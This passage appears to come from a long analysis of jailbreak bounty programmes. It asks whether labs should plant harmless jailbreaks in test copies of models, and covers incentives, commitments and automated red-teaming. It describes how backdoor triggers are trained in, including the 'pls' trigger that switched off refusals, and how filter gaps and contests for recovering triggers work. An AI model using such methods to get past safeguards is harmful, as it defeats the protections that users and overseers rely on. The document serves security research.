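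It may also be difficult to make a planted jailbreak resemble a real one. Many airports insert images of guns and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags to help screeners detect real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that these images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. An experienced jailbreak searcher might likewise notice that a planted weakness looks artificial.

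### Will the right people come?

If searchers differ in skill, moving money to the planted jailbreak changes who finds the programme worthwhile.

Suppose an expert is deciding whether to join the 46 searchers in the large-crowd example. If a new jailbreak exists, the expert has a 40% chance of finding it, eight times the usual 5%. If the lab plants nothing and offers $512,000 for a new jailbreak, an ordinary searcher expects to win $5,000 and the expert expects $40,000. If the lab offers $159,000 each for a planted jailbreak and a new one, the expert expects about $15,900. If the only prize is for a planted jailbreak that everyone finds, skill makes no difference and the expert expects the same $5,000 as everybody else. An expert who could earn $20,000 elsewhere would therefore join only if the lab planted nothing.

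This seems to matter in practice, since a few highly productive newcomers joined Google's programme after it raised its rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that other large bounty programmes had not raised theirs, so Google's had become relatively more attractive. A lab that cuts its prize for new jailbreaks to fund a planted one would be doing the reverse, and it might lose the few people it most needs even as its total number of searchers rises.

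A harder planted jailbreak would reduce this problem, because experts would be more likely than beginners to find it. The lab could also invite the experts separately and pay them a fee. If the lab believes only a handful of people could find a universal jailbreak, it should ask them, before moving any prize money, what would persuade them to take part.

### Does paying for a planted jailbreak feel like a trick?

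Somebody who spends weeks breaking a model's safeguards may be annoyed to learn that the lab left the weakness there on purpose. Five of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed already thought that companies might trick researchers to avoid paying them. One described a company that fixed a bug, lowered its severity rating, paid less than expected and stopped replying.

Planting gives a lab new ways to underpay searchers. In the two-searcher case, it could save $18,000 by claiming that a new jailbreak was the planted one. Equal prizes remove that incentive, but the lab could still claim that it had already paid somebody else for the planted jailbreak and that the latest report was a duplicate. Searchers need to know before they start that the lab has planted a jailbreak and how much it pays for finding it, and the lab needs to be able to prove afterwards which jailbreak it planted.

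If searchers trust the lab, a planted jailbreak could make their income steadier. The model assumes people care only about their average winnings, but many bug hunters dislike uncertain pay. Nine of the 24 interviewees in the study by Akgul and colleagues mentioned uncertainty about payment, and five said it kept them from hunting bugs full time.

Planting a jailbreak does little to attract risk-averse searchers if only one finder gets the prize. In the large-crowd example, each searcher has about a 1% chance of winning $512,000 without a planted jailbreak and about a 2% chance of winning $230,000 with one. Both gambles are worth $5,000 on average. To somebody with $50,000 in savings and a fairly typical dislike of risk (logarithmic utility), the first is worth about $1,200 and the second about $1,900. That person wouldn't give up $5,000 for either, so the lab would need a larger prize than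 the model predicts.

If the lab instead shares the $230,000 equally among everyone who finds the planted jailbreak, each of the 46 searchers can count on roughly $5,000. The lab's promise and expected payout stay the same. But a finder loses little by passing the jailbreak to friends, who can each claim a share without searching. Equal sharing is therefore safer in an invited bounty, where the lab knows who is taking part and can limit each person to one claim.

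## Building a planted jailbreak that is safe and can be proved

A planted jailbreak must harm nobody, take a reasonable amount of work to find, and leave evidence that outsiders can check. Gersbach and colleagues see no particular technical difficulty in adding a bug to software. Adding a jailbreak to a language model is harder, because engineers shape the model's behaviour by training it on examples, and training meant to change one behaviour often changes others.

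### What to plant, and where

A planted jailbreak should release only a marker, an invented fact that is useless outside the bounty. For example, a lab could invent a substance and forbid a test model to explain how to make it. A searcher who extracts the recipe has beaten the safeguards but learned nothing dangerous. A jailbreak the lab didn't plant would release the same recipe, so searchers can't tell from the recipe which kind they have found and still have a reason to report it.

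One option is to train the weakness, which security researchers call a backdoor, into a separate copy of the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that makes the model do a certain thing if it sees a trigger phrase. To make a harmless one, the lab would train the copy on a mix of requests that contain the trigger and receive the marker, and similar requests that lack the trigger and receive a refusal.

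Alternatively, the lab can leave the model's training alone and add an exception to the test copy's filter. For example, the exception might let through answers about the invented substance when the request is written as a crossword clue. The model itself must answer questions about the substance, so that only the filter blocks those answers. The filter still blocks everything else.

| | Bug in ordinary software | Trigger trained into a test copy | Gap in a test copy's filter |
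|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Usually few, and tests can find them | Common and hard to trace | Few if the gap is a line of code, possibly many if the lab retrains the filter |
| Removal | Delete the lines | Delete the whole copy | Delete the exception |
| Realism | Can pass for a genuine mistake | Low for a secret phrase, better for a style of request | Fairly good, since many real jailbreaks disguise a request |
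| Danger of opening a real hole | Depends on what the bug exposes | High | Low if the exception covers only the marker |

### Side effects, and why the public model is the wrong place

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained triggers into about 800 copies of six open models. In some copies, adding the word "pls" to a harmful request switched off the model's refusals. When they tried thousands of random strings in place of "pls" on one of these copies, the median string got harmful answers to 53% of requests. They treat such broad weakness as a sign of tampering.

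They also trained some models as filters that would treat a harmful request as safe when the trigger was present. For one of these filters, 97% of random strings had the same effect as the trigger. That is a good reason to write a filter gap as code instead of retraining the filter.

A model trained to respond to one idea can also respond to related ideas. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the response, with success rates of up to 97%. Scores on a test of truthfulness changed by up to 10 percentage points, even when the trigger was only supposed to change the tone of the answers. Average scores across four general tests changed by no more than about 2.5 points, so a lab that checked only the average might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

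None of these triggers released a harmless marker, and a lab could train its copy more carefully. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, say that naive methods "often fry the models" and doubt that anyone would deploy the results. A lab can check for such damage by running the same known jailbreaks against the test copy and an unmodified copy. If more of them succeed on the test copy, planting the jailbreak has made the model easier to break.

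Undoing the training is not a reliable fix. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the models' attention heads, one of the main components of a language model, the refusal triggers' success rate fell only from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. Triggers that made answers more negative survived better, and sometimes grew stronger after the researchers deleted 90% of a model.

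A lab should never plant a jailbreak in a model that the public is using. Attackers could exploit any other hole that the training opened by accident, ordinary users might set off the trigger, and the lab could not be sure of removing the jailbreak. Customers would also be right to object to a company weakening a product they rely on. Anthropic already gives bounty participants a separate copy of its model, so planting a jailbreak in a separate copy would not be a big change. The copy should otherwise match the public version as closely as possible, and staff should try every reported jailbreak on both.

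### Two contests to find planted behaviour

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at a machine-learning security conference. The organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2, a small open model, to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt ended in a secret string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice". Contestants received all five copies and looked for strings that would make the answers as harmful as possible, as scored by another AI model. The prizes totalled $7,000, and the organisers received 12 valid entries.

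One contestant recovered that string exactly, and missed only the exclamation mark at the end of another. The top two entries both relied on traces of the planting. They compared how the five copies represented each word fragment internally, then concentrated on the fragments that differed most. A searcher with only a chat window could not do this. But *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that models with planted triggers tend to memorise the examples used to plant those triggers, and can be made to leak them. Searchers may therefore learn to detect planting, which does not help them find real weaknesses.

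On one of the five copies, the winning team found a string that shared no word fragment with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did. A lab that plants a jailbreak hopes for this result, but it is weak evidence here because the organisers had put the triggers into a quarter of the training data and rewarded harmful answers whether or not a team had found the planted string. No team beat the planted trigger on the other four copies.

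The trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem in February 2026, when it planted hidden behaviour in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, and in a much smaller warm-up model. In the rules, which *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* quotes, the firm said only that each model had "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". According to zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants could download the complete models, and the firm apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time on the training.

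In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard writes that about 15 people solved the warm-up, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two large models. The planted behaviours were harmless. The warm-up model was supposed to recite the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi. The first large model was supposed to take a position in the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, and work out the next one.

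The warm-up trigger was broader than Jane Street intended and often fired when somebody just mentioned pi. It was also unreliable. In the puzzle's help thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, an entrant told ricsonc that six versions of the digits had produced the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled runs. Some ordinary jailbreak prompts produced it every time.

Several entrants found odd behaviour that nobody had planted. tushard discovered that putting "Hello." in the instructions to the first large model made it write a login check that compared passwords as plain text, while "bananas" did not. zxsimon and a friend thought the same model's secret might be endless repetition of "ODE", and their control experiments seemed to support this. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solving all three large models. If Jane Street had been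 paying for each discovery, it would have had to settle many disputes over which ones counted.

### Setting the difficulty

An easy planted jailbreak attracts the most searchers, but they can find it without looking for the kind of weakness the lab wants reported. In the extreme case of a secret password, people would try to guess it or look for traces of the training, and neither is much like devising a universal jailbreak. A planted jailbreak triggered by a particular way of disguising requests is more useful, because searchers have to try many disguises and one of the others may be a new jailbreak. However, it is also likely to be harder to find.

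The larger a lab's budget, the harder its planted jailbreak can be to find. Suppose the lab in the running example offered $230,000 for a planted jailbreak that each searcher had a 5% chance of finding, the same chance as for a new one. About 40 people would search, compared with 46 if everyone were sure to find it. Offering the same amount for a new jailbreak would attract only about six people, because it might not exist. A lab with only $50,000 should plant a much easier one, which perhaps a third to a half of serious searchers would find.

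The lab can check how hard the planted jailbreak is to find by hiring pilot testers who resemble the expected searchers. The testers should have the same access, information and number of hours as the searchers, and they must not enter the bounty or talk about it. Staff should record how long each tester takes and what they try. The planted jailbreak is too easy if most testers find it on the first afternoon, and too artificial if those who succeed do so by comparing the test copy with the public model.

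At $50 an hour, a full pilot with ten people working 100 hours each would cost $50,000, a small lab's entire prize budget. Its estimate of the success rate would also be rough. If five of the ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 24% and 76%. If none did, it could still be as high as one in four. A pilot of this size can catch a bad mistake, but it can't tell 40% from 60%.

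Even experienced puzzle-makers need a pilot. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* says that the firm had got the difficulty of an earlier puzzle right "mostly by luck", and nobody then solved two of its three large models in 2026. Hints are an easy way to correct a target that turns out too hard. A month before their deadline, Rando and colleagues announced that none of the strings contained spaces and that some were readable English. To avoid suspicion of favouritism, a lab could write its hints in advance and publish the dates on which everyone will receive them.

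### Proving that the jailbreak was there from the start

If the prizes for planted and new jailbreaks differ, a finder may want proof that a jailbreak was planted. Proof matters even more if nobody finds the planted jailbreak, which would happen about 14% of the time in the $230,000 example. Searchers might then suspect that the lab had advertised a jailbreak that never existed. Gersbach and colleagues suggest several ways to prove that it did exist.

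The simplest way to prove that a planted bug exists is to show it to a notary, who confirms this in writing. For an AI model, the witness should be able to run the test copy and watch the jailbreak work, as an independent testing organisation could. Searchers then have to trust the witness.

A lab can use encryption to give searchers the evidence in advance without letting them read it. A trusted party, perhaps the platform that hosts the bounty, creates a pair of keys for each searcher. Before the search begins, the lab encrypts a file describing the planted bug with the searcher's public key and sends it to them. When the bounty closes, the trusted party gives each searcher the private key that decrypts their file. If the trusted party leaked a key early, the searcher who got it could claim the prize without searching.

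The same arrangement works when the lab wants to plant a jailbreak only some of the time. The trusted party tosses a weighted coin and tells the lab whether to plant one. If the answer is no, the trusted party later issues blank keys, which show searchers that no jailbreak was planted. Gersbach and colleagues note that a lab would gain nothing by planting one anyway, because the lab would have to pay for that jailbreak as if it were new.

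A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. The lab could use one to convince searchers, before they start, that its system contains a planted bug, without giving any clue to where it is. Gersbach and colleagues warn that the tools have to cope with bugs that take many steps to run. A large language model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes, so a proof about its answers is probably impractical for now. An exception that an engineer has written into a filter is a better candidate because it is ordinary software.

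### A commitment, step by step

A cryptographic commitment needs no trusted party to hold the secret, and an engineer can make one in a few minutes:

1. The lab writes a file that describes the trigger, the marker and the test copy.
2. It adds a long random value to the file.
3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code.
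4. It publishes the code before the bounty opens and keeps the file secret.
5. When the bounty closes, it publishes the file, including the random value. Anyone can run the same function and check that the codes match.

The random value stops people from guessing the file's contents. If the file held only a short phrase, a searcher could hash millions of likely phrases with SHA-256 and look for a match. In an example on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist, the secret is the name "MyBitcoinHackingName" followed by 64 random characters. The writer advises keeping three copies of the original, since nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. The writer also warns that dates can give a secret away, because an account created just before the commitment would be an obvious suspect. A lab might have the same problem if a test copy's release date shows when engineers altered it.

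A contributor to the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist used a commitment this way when announcing a plan to slip vulnerabilities into three Bitcoin projects to test their reviewers. The contributor published a hash of the username that would submit the vulnerabilities. If reviewers caught a vulnerability, the contributor would reveal the username publicly, and if they missed it, the contributor would report it to the project privately.

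The security company Vulcora used a commitment in a July 2026 AI contest, described in *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*. The company released seven small models, one with a hidden trigger sentence, and promised to publish the answer on 21 July. The commitment covered the trigger and the hashes of all seven models, so Vulcora could not swap a model or change the answer after the contest began.

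### When the model's answers vary

A commitment proves that the lab wrote down a particular trigger before a particular date, but not that the trigger works. Anyone can usually confirm a software bug by running the program, but a language model may give a different answer each time. Jane Street's warm-up trigger shows how far the actual behaviour can differ from the intended behaviour.

The committed file should therefore also contain the settings for running the model and a rule for what counts as working. For example, Vulcora tells entrants in *protora-mbd-challenge-2* to load the model at a specified numerical precision because a lower one breaks the hidden mechanism. The rule might say that a trigger works if it releases the marker in at least 16 of 20 fresh attempts. A trigger that succeeds in 90% of attempts would pass this test about 96% of the time, while one that succeeds in half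 would pass less than 1% of the time.

Searchers who use the model only through a website can't compute its hash, so they have to trust the lab's claim that they attacked the model named in the commitment. An outside witness could check this during the bounty, which is a reason to combine a commitment with something like the notary.

A lab could also cheat without breaking its commitment. It could publish several commitments and open only the most convenient one, or plant a jailbreak too obscure for anyone to find. The lab should state in the rules how many commitments it has published and that it will open all of them. If someone outside the lab has confirmed the pilot testers' results, including those results in the committed file would show that the lab had grounds for calling the jailbreak findable.

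If the marker appears, staff can decide which prize the report deserves by trying the same technique on the unmodified twin, with the invented recipe protected in the same way. If the technique works on both models, it is a new jailbreak. If it works only on the test copy, it is either the planted jailbreak or an accident of the planting, and the lab should pay the planted prize in either case, because searchers can't see which trigger the lab intended. Otherwise someone who found an overly broad trigger, like the one that responded to any mention of pi, could lose the money because of the lab's mistake.

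### Planting many flaws to estimate what is left

Software testers have planted faults since the 1970s for a different purpose, to estimate how many real ones remain. The method is called error seeding and is usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM. Suppose engineers plant 20 faults in a program, and testers who don't know which faults were planted find 15 of them, or three quarters, along with 6 real ones. If the testers also found three quarters of the real faults, the program had 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 of them, and 2 remain.

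The calculation assumes that planted and new flaws are equally hard to find. Planted flaws are often easier, because engineers tend to plant simple mistakes, while the new flaws are those that earlier tests missed. If testers found only a quarter of the new flaws, the 6 they found would be out of 24, and 18 would remain instead of 2. Even if the assumption holds, 20 planted flaws are a small sample. The true discovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, which would put the total number of new flaws between about 7 and 11.

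Jailbreaks fit the assumption poorly for the same reason. Before opening a bounty, a lab will have fixed the weaknesses its own staff could find. Jailbreaks are also hard to count, since one technique may work in thousands of wordings. Training 20 triggers into one model would also risk 20 sets of side effects, some of which searchers might report as new jailbreaks.

One planted jailbreak is enough to attract searchers, but not enough for error seeding. If somebody finds it, the discovery rate is 100%, and the formula implies that no new jailbreaks remain. A lab that wants this kind of estimate should plant many weaknesses in a separate experiment with paid testers, where it doesn't have to promise a prize for each one.

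With one planted jailbreak, the lab can estimate how many people searched. If half of the pilot testers found it and 20 searchers report it, about 40 people probably made a serious attempt. This works only if everyone who finds it has a reason to report it, so the lab must pay every finder something, not just the first.

That count helps the lab interpret an empty result. Suppose the lab initially thought there was a 50% chance that a new jailbreak existed, and those 40 people found none. If each had a 5% chance of finding one that existed, the lab should lower its estimate to about 11%. If each had a 1% chance, it should lower its estimate only to about 40%. The lab can't use finds of the planted jailbreak to work out which rate is right unless the planted jailbreak is as hard to find as a new one.

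## Recalculating when searchers use AI models

An AI-assisted searcher may be able to attack a model for a few hundred dollars instead of several thousand. In the entry model of Gersbach and colleagues, a lab has no reason to plant a jailbreak when searching costs so little, because even a modest prize attracts as many people as the lab wants. But the entry model assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently, and people who rely on the same AI model may all find and miss the same jailbreaks.

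### The budget test at lower search costs

The table shows the results of rerunning the budget test for the lab in the running example, changing only the search cost. The last two columns are for a lab that can promise $50,000.

| Search cost | Searchers wanted | Budget that suffices without planting | Searchers that $50,000 attracts without planting | Extra average gain from planting with $50,000 |
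|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 46 | $512,000 | 0 | $343,000 |
| $2,000 | 64 | $268,000 | 0 | $663,000 |
| $1,000 | 78 | $160,000 | 9 | $506,000 |
| $500 | 92 | $93,000 | 45 | $74,000 |
| $230 | 108 | $50,000 | 108 | $0 |
| $100 | 124 | $24,900 | 250 | $0 |

As the cost c falls, the number of searchers the lab wants grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1/c, because each extra searcher is less likely to find something the others missed. Cutting the cost to a tenth always adds 46 searchers, whether it falls from $5,000 to $500 or from $500 to $50.

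The number of searches the lab can afford grows much faster as the cost per search, c, falls, roughly in proportion to 1/c. Searchers as a group spend what they expect to win, and a $50,000 prize for a jailbreak with an even chance of existing is worth at most $25,000 to them. That covers at most 25 searches at $1,000 each, or 250 at $100 each.

The two numbers are equal at a cost of about $230. Below that, a $50,000 budget no longer constrains the lab, so planting cannot help. At $100, offering the full $50,000 would attract twice as many people as the lab wants, so the lab should cut the prize to about $24,900.

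Cheaper searches, however, make planting more valuable before they make it useless. When a search costs $2,000, nobody looks for a new jailbreak that pays $50,000, because even a lone searcher expects to win only $1,250. The same reward for an easy planted jailbreak attracts 25 people, compared with 10 when a search costs $5,000. The benefit of planting peaks at about $815,000, when a search costs $1,250. A lab therefore needs to know how much cheaper AI has made searching before it gives up on planting.

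AI may also change q, the chance that a searcher finds an existing jailbreak. The required budget depends only on the ratio of c to q, so doubling q has the same effect as halving the cost. If AI doubled q and halved the cost, the budget at $1,000 would fall from $160,000 to about $53,000.

But cheaper searches may also be less effective. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a search from $5,000 to $100, but mostly by repeating well-known tricks, so that q falls from 0.05 to 0.001. The lab would still have to promise $512,000, and it would want about 2,300 searchers instead of 46. If q fell below 0.0001, a $100 search would cost more than it was worth to the lab, and planting an easy jailbreak would attract searchers the lab would be better off without.

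Searchers with low costs can also drive out those with higher costs. If competition from people with $100 costs cuts an ordinary searcher's expected winnings to $100, an expert who is eight times as likely to find the jailbreak can expect to win only about $800. That expert will stay away if searching means giving up $5,000 of other work.

### What automated jailbreak search costs now

In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, a system that uses its Claude models to look for weaknesses in safeguards without human direction. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, gives these comparisons:

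- In one bounty on Anthropic's biology classifiers, people spent a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.
- In biology tests, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations, and tied in the other.
- In cybersecurity tests, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.
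- In a test of whether a model would leak its private reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak. Human experts needed about 102,200.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) had reported what appears to be the same biology result in October and said the system found the weaknesses within 48 hours.

Three and a half hours of a person's time at $50 an hour would cost $175, below the $230 threshold. But an outsider would also have to pay for the AI model, which can cost more than the person's time. Trent Brunson of the security company Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company checking a large body of software with Claude might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realising it.

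Outsiders may not have tools as good as the labs' own. OpenAI used an in-house system, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6 against hidden instructions. According to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026), the system works too well to release. Anvil's results are therefore better evidence of what a lab can do to its own models than of an ordinary bounty participant's cost or success rate.

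The cost also depends heavily on which model is targeted. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

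If an outsider could find a jailbreak for $300 on average, the lab in the running example could attract all the searchers it wanted by promising less than $5,000, so it would not need planted jailbreaks to stay within its budget. The models that were not jailbroken in the test come from the two labs that run universal jailbreak bounties, and the test did not establish how much a successful search against those models would cost.

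Better safeguards have meanwhile made searching harder. Fredrikson of Gray Swan told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, participants jailbroke some models within minutes and usually broke even the best-protected ones within about a day. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. AI tools make any given model cheaper to search, but a serious attempt on the latest, best-guarded model could still become more expensive.

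### When searchers find the same things

The following extension, which allows for shared results, is not part of the papers by Gersbach and colleagues.

Suppose n people search for a jailbreak that exists, and each has probability q of finding it. With probability s, they all share one result: either everyone finds the jailbreak or nobody does. The group then succeeds with probability q, as if only one person had searched. With probability 1 − s, their searches are independent, and somebody succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

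P = sq + (1 − s)[1 − (1 − q)^n].

The next table uses q = 0.05 and 100 searchers. Its third column gives the number of fully independent searchers who would have the same chance of success.

| How often all searchers share one result | Chance that somebody finds the jailbreak | Equivalent independent searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.99 | 100 |
| Half the time | 0.52 | 14 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.14 | 3 |

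Inviting more people barely helps. If everyone gets the same result 90% of the time, even an unlimited number of people would succeed only 14.5% of the time.

Shared results can also make a budget binding again, because searchers as a group win less often. At a search cost of $100, the lab would now want 78 searchers and would have to promise about $109,000 to attract them, compared with $24,900 if they searched independently. If it could promise only $50,000, it would attract about 31.

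Planting a jailbreak would bring in the other 47, but they would raise the chance of finding an existing new jailbreak only from 12.4% to 14.3%. The lab would gain about $15,000 on average, which is less than a full pilot test of the planted jailbreak could cost.

The lab would do better to pay people who search in different ways. If it divided the same 100 people between two AI models whose results were unrelated, the chance of success would rise from 14% to 26%. With five unrelated models and 20 people using each, it would be 44%. These figures are upper limits, because different companies' models are trained on much of the same text and so are unlikely to be completely unrelated. In an invited bounty, the lab could ask applicants which tools they use and admit people who use different ones, including some who work by hand.

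The all-or-nothing assumption is crude, because real searchers probably try some of the same things but not others, and a skilled person may use a common model in an unusual way. The lab could estimate the overlap by asking a few invited searchers to log everything they try, including what fails. Reports alone are not enough, because they leave out the ideas that everybody tried without success.

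### The lab's own automated testing

A lab that runs a system such as Anvil or GPT-Red adds a searcher that needs no prize. Gersbach and colleagues analyse this case in *Crowdsearch*, where an "expert" always searches. The expert may find what the others would miss, but each of the others has a smaller chance of winning, so fewer of them enter.

Either effect can be larger. Both outcomes occur in the paper's example where costs cluster just below the prize and everyone who searches finds the target. With two invited outsiders, adding an expert who succeeds about 11% of the time lowers the total success rate from 31.1% to 29.2%. With five, adding an expert who succeeds about 6% of the time raises it from 29.5% to 29.9%. In both cases, adding the expert has the same effect as inviting one more outsider.

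AI could make jailbreak searching more like this example. People who rent the same model pay the same price for it, so their costs are more alike, and better tools may make targets easier to find.

In that example the expert competes for the prize. A lab would keep the prize if its own system found the jailbreak. Outsiders' expected winnings are therefore multiplied by 1 − r, where r is the probability that the system succeeds. The table applies this to the running example, with a $50,000 prize and a $1,000 search cost. It assumes outsiders know r and must decide whether to search before learning what the lab's system has found.

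| Chance that the lab's system finds an existing jailbreak | Outsiders who search | Chance that anyone finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 37% |
| 10% | 5 | 29% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

A mediocre system does harm here because it drives away outsiders who together would have done better. The lab's system has to succeed more than 37% of the time to make up for losing all of them.

The lab can avoid most of this loss by running its own tests and repairing what it finds before opening the bounty. If its system has a 20% chance of finding an existing jailbreak and finds nothing, outsiders should lower their estimate of the chance that a jailbreak exists from 50% to 44%. About four of them would still search, and the overall chance of finding an existing jailbreak would be 35% instead of 20%.

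In-house testing can also cancel out the effect of cheaper search on the budget. Suppose AI lowers outsiders' search cost from $5,000 to $1,000, but the lab's own testing and repairs reduce the chance that a jailbreak remains from 0.5 to 0.1. The lab would still have to promise $512,000.

That gives a lab that has tested its model well a better reason to plant a jailbreak than the first table suggests. The lab's testing makes the prize for a new jailbreak less attractive, but it doesn't affect the prize for a planted one as long as the lab keeps the planted jailbreak out of those tests. In the example where the lab's system succeeds 20% of the time, offering the whole $50,000 for an easy planted jailbreak would attract about 50 outsiders. If a new jailbreak exists, they and the lab's system would together find it 93% of the time.

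This figure again assumes that outsiders search independently of the lab. If they use the same AI model as the lab, they will tend to rediscover jailbreaks the lab has already fixed. In that case, a bounty is most useful for attracting people who search differently.

### DARPA's contest with planted flaws

The closest evidence on AI systems searching among planted flaws comes from ordinary software. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered AI systems that tried to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final involved about 143 hours of searching, and that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

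The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand. They drew on past flaws but changed them so that AI models couldn't recall the answers from training data. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, they added support for made-up network protocols, including one called "totallyfineprotocl", and put errors in the new code. They also made curl copy part of a website's reply into a 64-byte space without checking that it would fit. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's lead developer judged these flaws straightforward and suspected that many newer tools could find them.

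The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. Zhang and colleagues could find 34 of the flaws in the final without AI by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. But six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

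The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Every team found at least one. This supports the assumption that a searcher looking for planted flaws can also find real ones, at least in software. However, the organisers also included at least eight projects with no planted flaws to see whether the systems would find real ones there.

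DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof of a flaw, repair, assessment of another report, or bundle of related findings as a separate success, so $152 is not the average cost of finding a flaw. At $152 each, the total spending of $359,000 implies about 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues' results imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed, so DARPA's average probably includes many duplicates.

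The $359,000 works out to between $4,500 and $5,000 per distinct flaw, including the cost of repairs. This figure excludes the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems. Each team spent an average of about $1,000 per project on computing and AI models. If a jailbreak search cost the same, planting jailbreaks would greatly help a lab with $50,000 to promise.

The teams often found the same flaws. Based on the figures in Zhang and colleagues, they made about 203 correct finds of roughly 79 distinct flaws, an average of between two and three teams per discovered flaw. One system malfunctioned and submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

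About 94% of the teams' spending on AI models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, so similar models may explain some of the overlap. But independent searchers would also find the same easy flaws, and the count does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The contest also can't show whether planting flaws persuades people to search:

- Every finalist had already qualified and was competing for top prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.
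- The organisers supplied the computing budgets, so no team had to weigh its own search costs against its chance of finding a flaw.
- Planted and real flaws both earned points, and the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) did not disclose how many flaws the organisers had planted.
- No comparable group of teams competed without planted flaws.

To measure the effect on incentives, an organiser would have to plant flaws in randomly chosen projects, tell searchers which ones, and let them decide where to spend their own money.

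After the final, DARPA offered the same seven teams another $1.4 million for finding and repairing flaws in important software, but this time it planted none. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in all. By the time the offer ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They found far more real flaws than in the final, but they had months instead of days and began with working systems that DARPA had helped pay for. The result shows that planted flaws are unnecessary when capable searchers already have their tools and the prizes for real flaws are large enough.

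To do this work, the teams had to modify their systems to find real flaws instead of the synthetic ones in the contest. If most of a lab's prize money were for a planted jailbreak, jailbreak searchers might instead adapt their automated systems to find planted ones. Once built, such a system would cost little to run again, and it could win prizes in one bounty after another without getting any better at finding new jailbreaks.

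## Handling large numbers of cheap reports

When searching for jailbreaks takes little effort, a lab may run out of staff time before it runs out of prize money. Staff must read each report, try the jailbreak, judge the model's answers and reply to the sender. A prize that attracts more people adds to this work.

### Triage as a second budget

Suppose AI has cut the cost of a search to $100 in the running example. The lab wants 124 searchers and can attract them by promising a prize of about $24,900. If each searcher files 20 reports, and each report takes $200 of staff time to check (two hours at $100 an hour), checking all 2,480 reports costs $496,000, about 20 times the prize.

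The delay could be worse than the expense. Five people working 40-hour weeks can check 800 reports during an eight-week bounty. If they read reports in order of arrival, a new jailbreak reported on the last day would go unchecked for another 17 weeks, and anyone else who had found it could keep using it.

The budget test can account for triage by adding its staff cost per searcher, t, to the search cost, c. The number of searchers the lab wants is then κ = ln(wmq/(c + t))/q.

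| Reports per searcher | Staff cost per searcher | Searchers wanted | Lab's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (triage is free) | $0 | 124 | $986,000 |
| 4 | $800 | 80 | $910,000 |
| 20 | $4,000 | 50 | $713,000 |
| 100 | $20,000 | 18 | $232,000 |

A lab that ignored triage and attracted 124 people with 20 reports each would gain only about $490,000 on average. It could raise that to $713,000 by cutting the prize to about $10,900, so that only 50 people took part. Limiting each person to four reports would be better still, if searchers can tell which of their reports are good. If each person sent 250 reports, even the first searcher would cost the lab more than the search is worth.

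Labs plant jailbreaks to attract more searchers, so planting one doesn't help a lab that has too few triage staff and already gets more reports than it can read.

### Software bounties that ran short of staff

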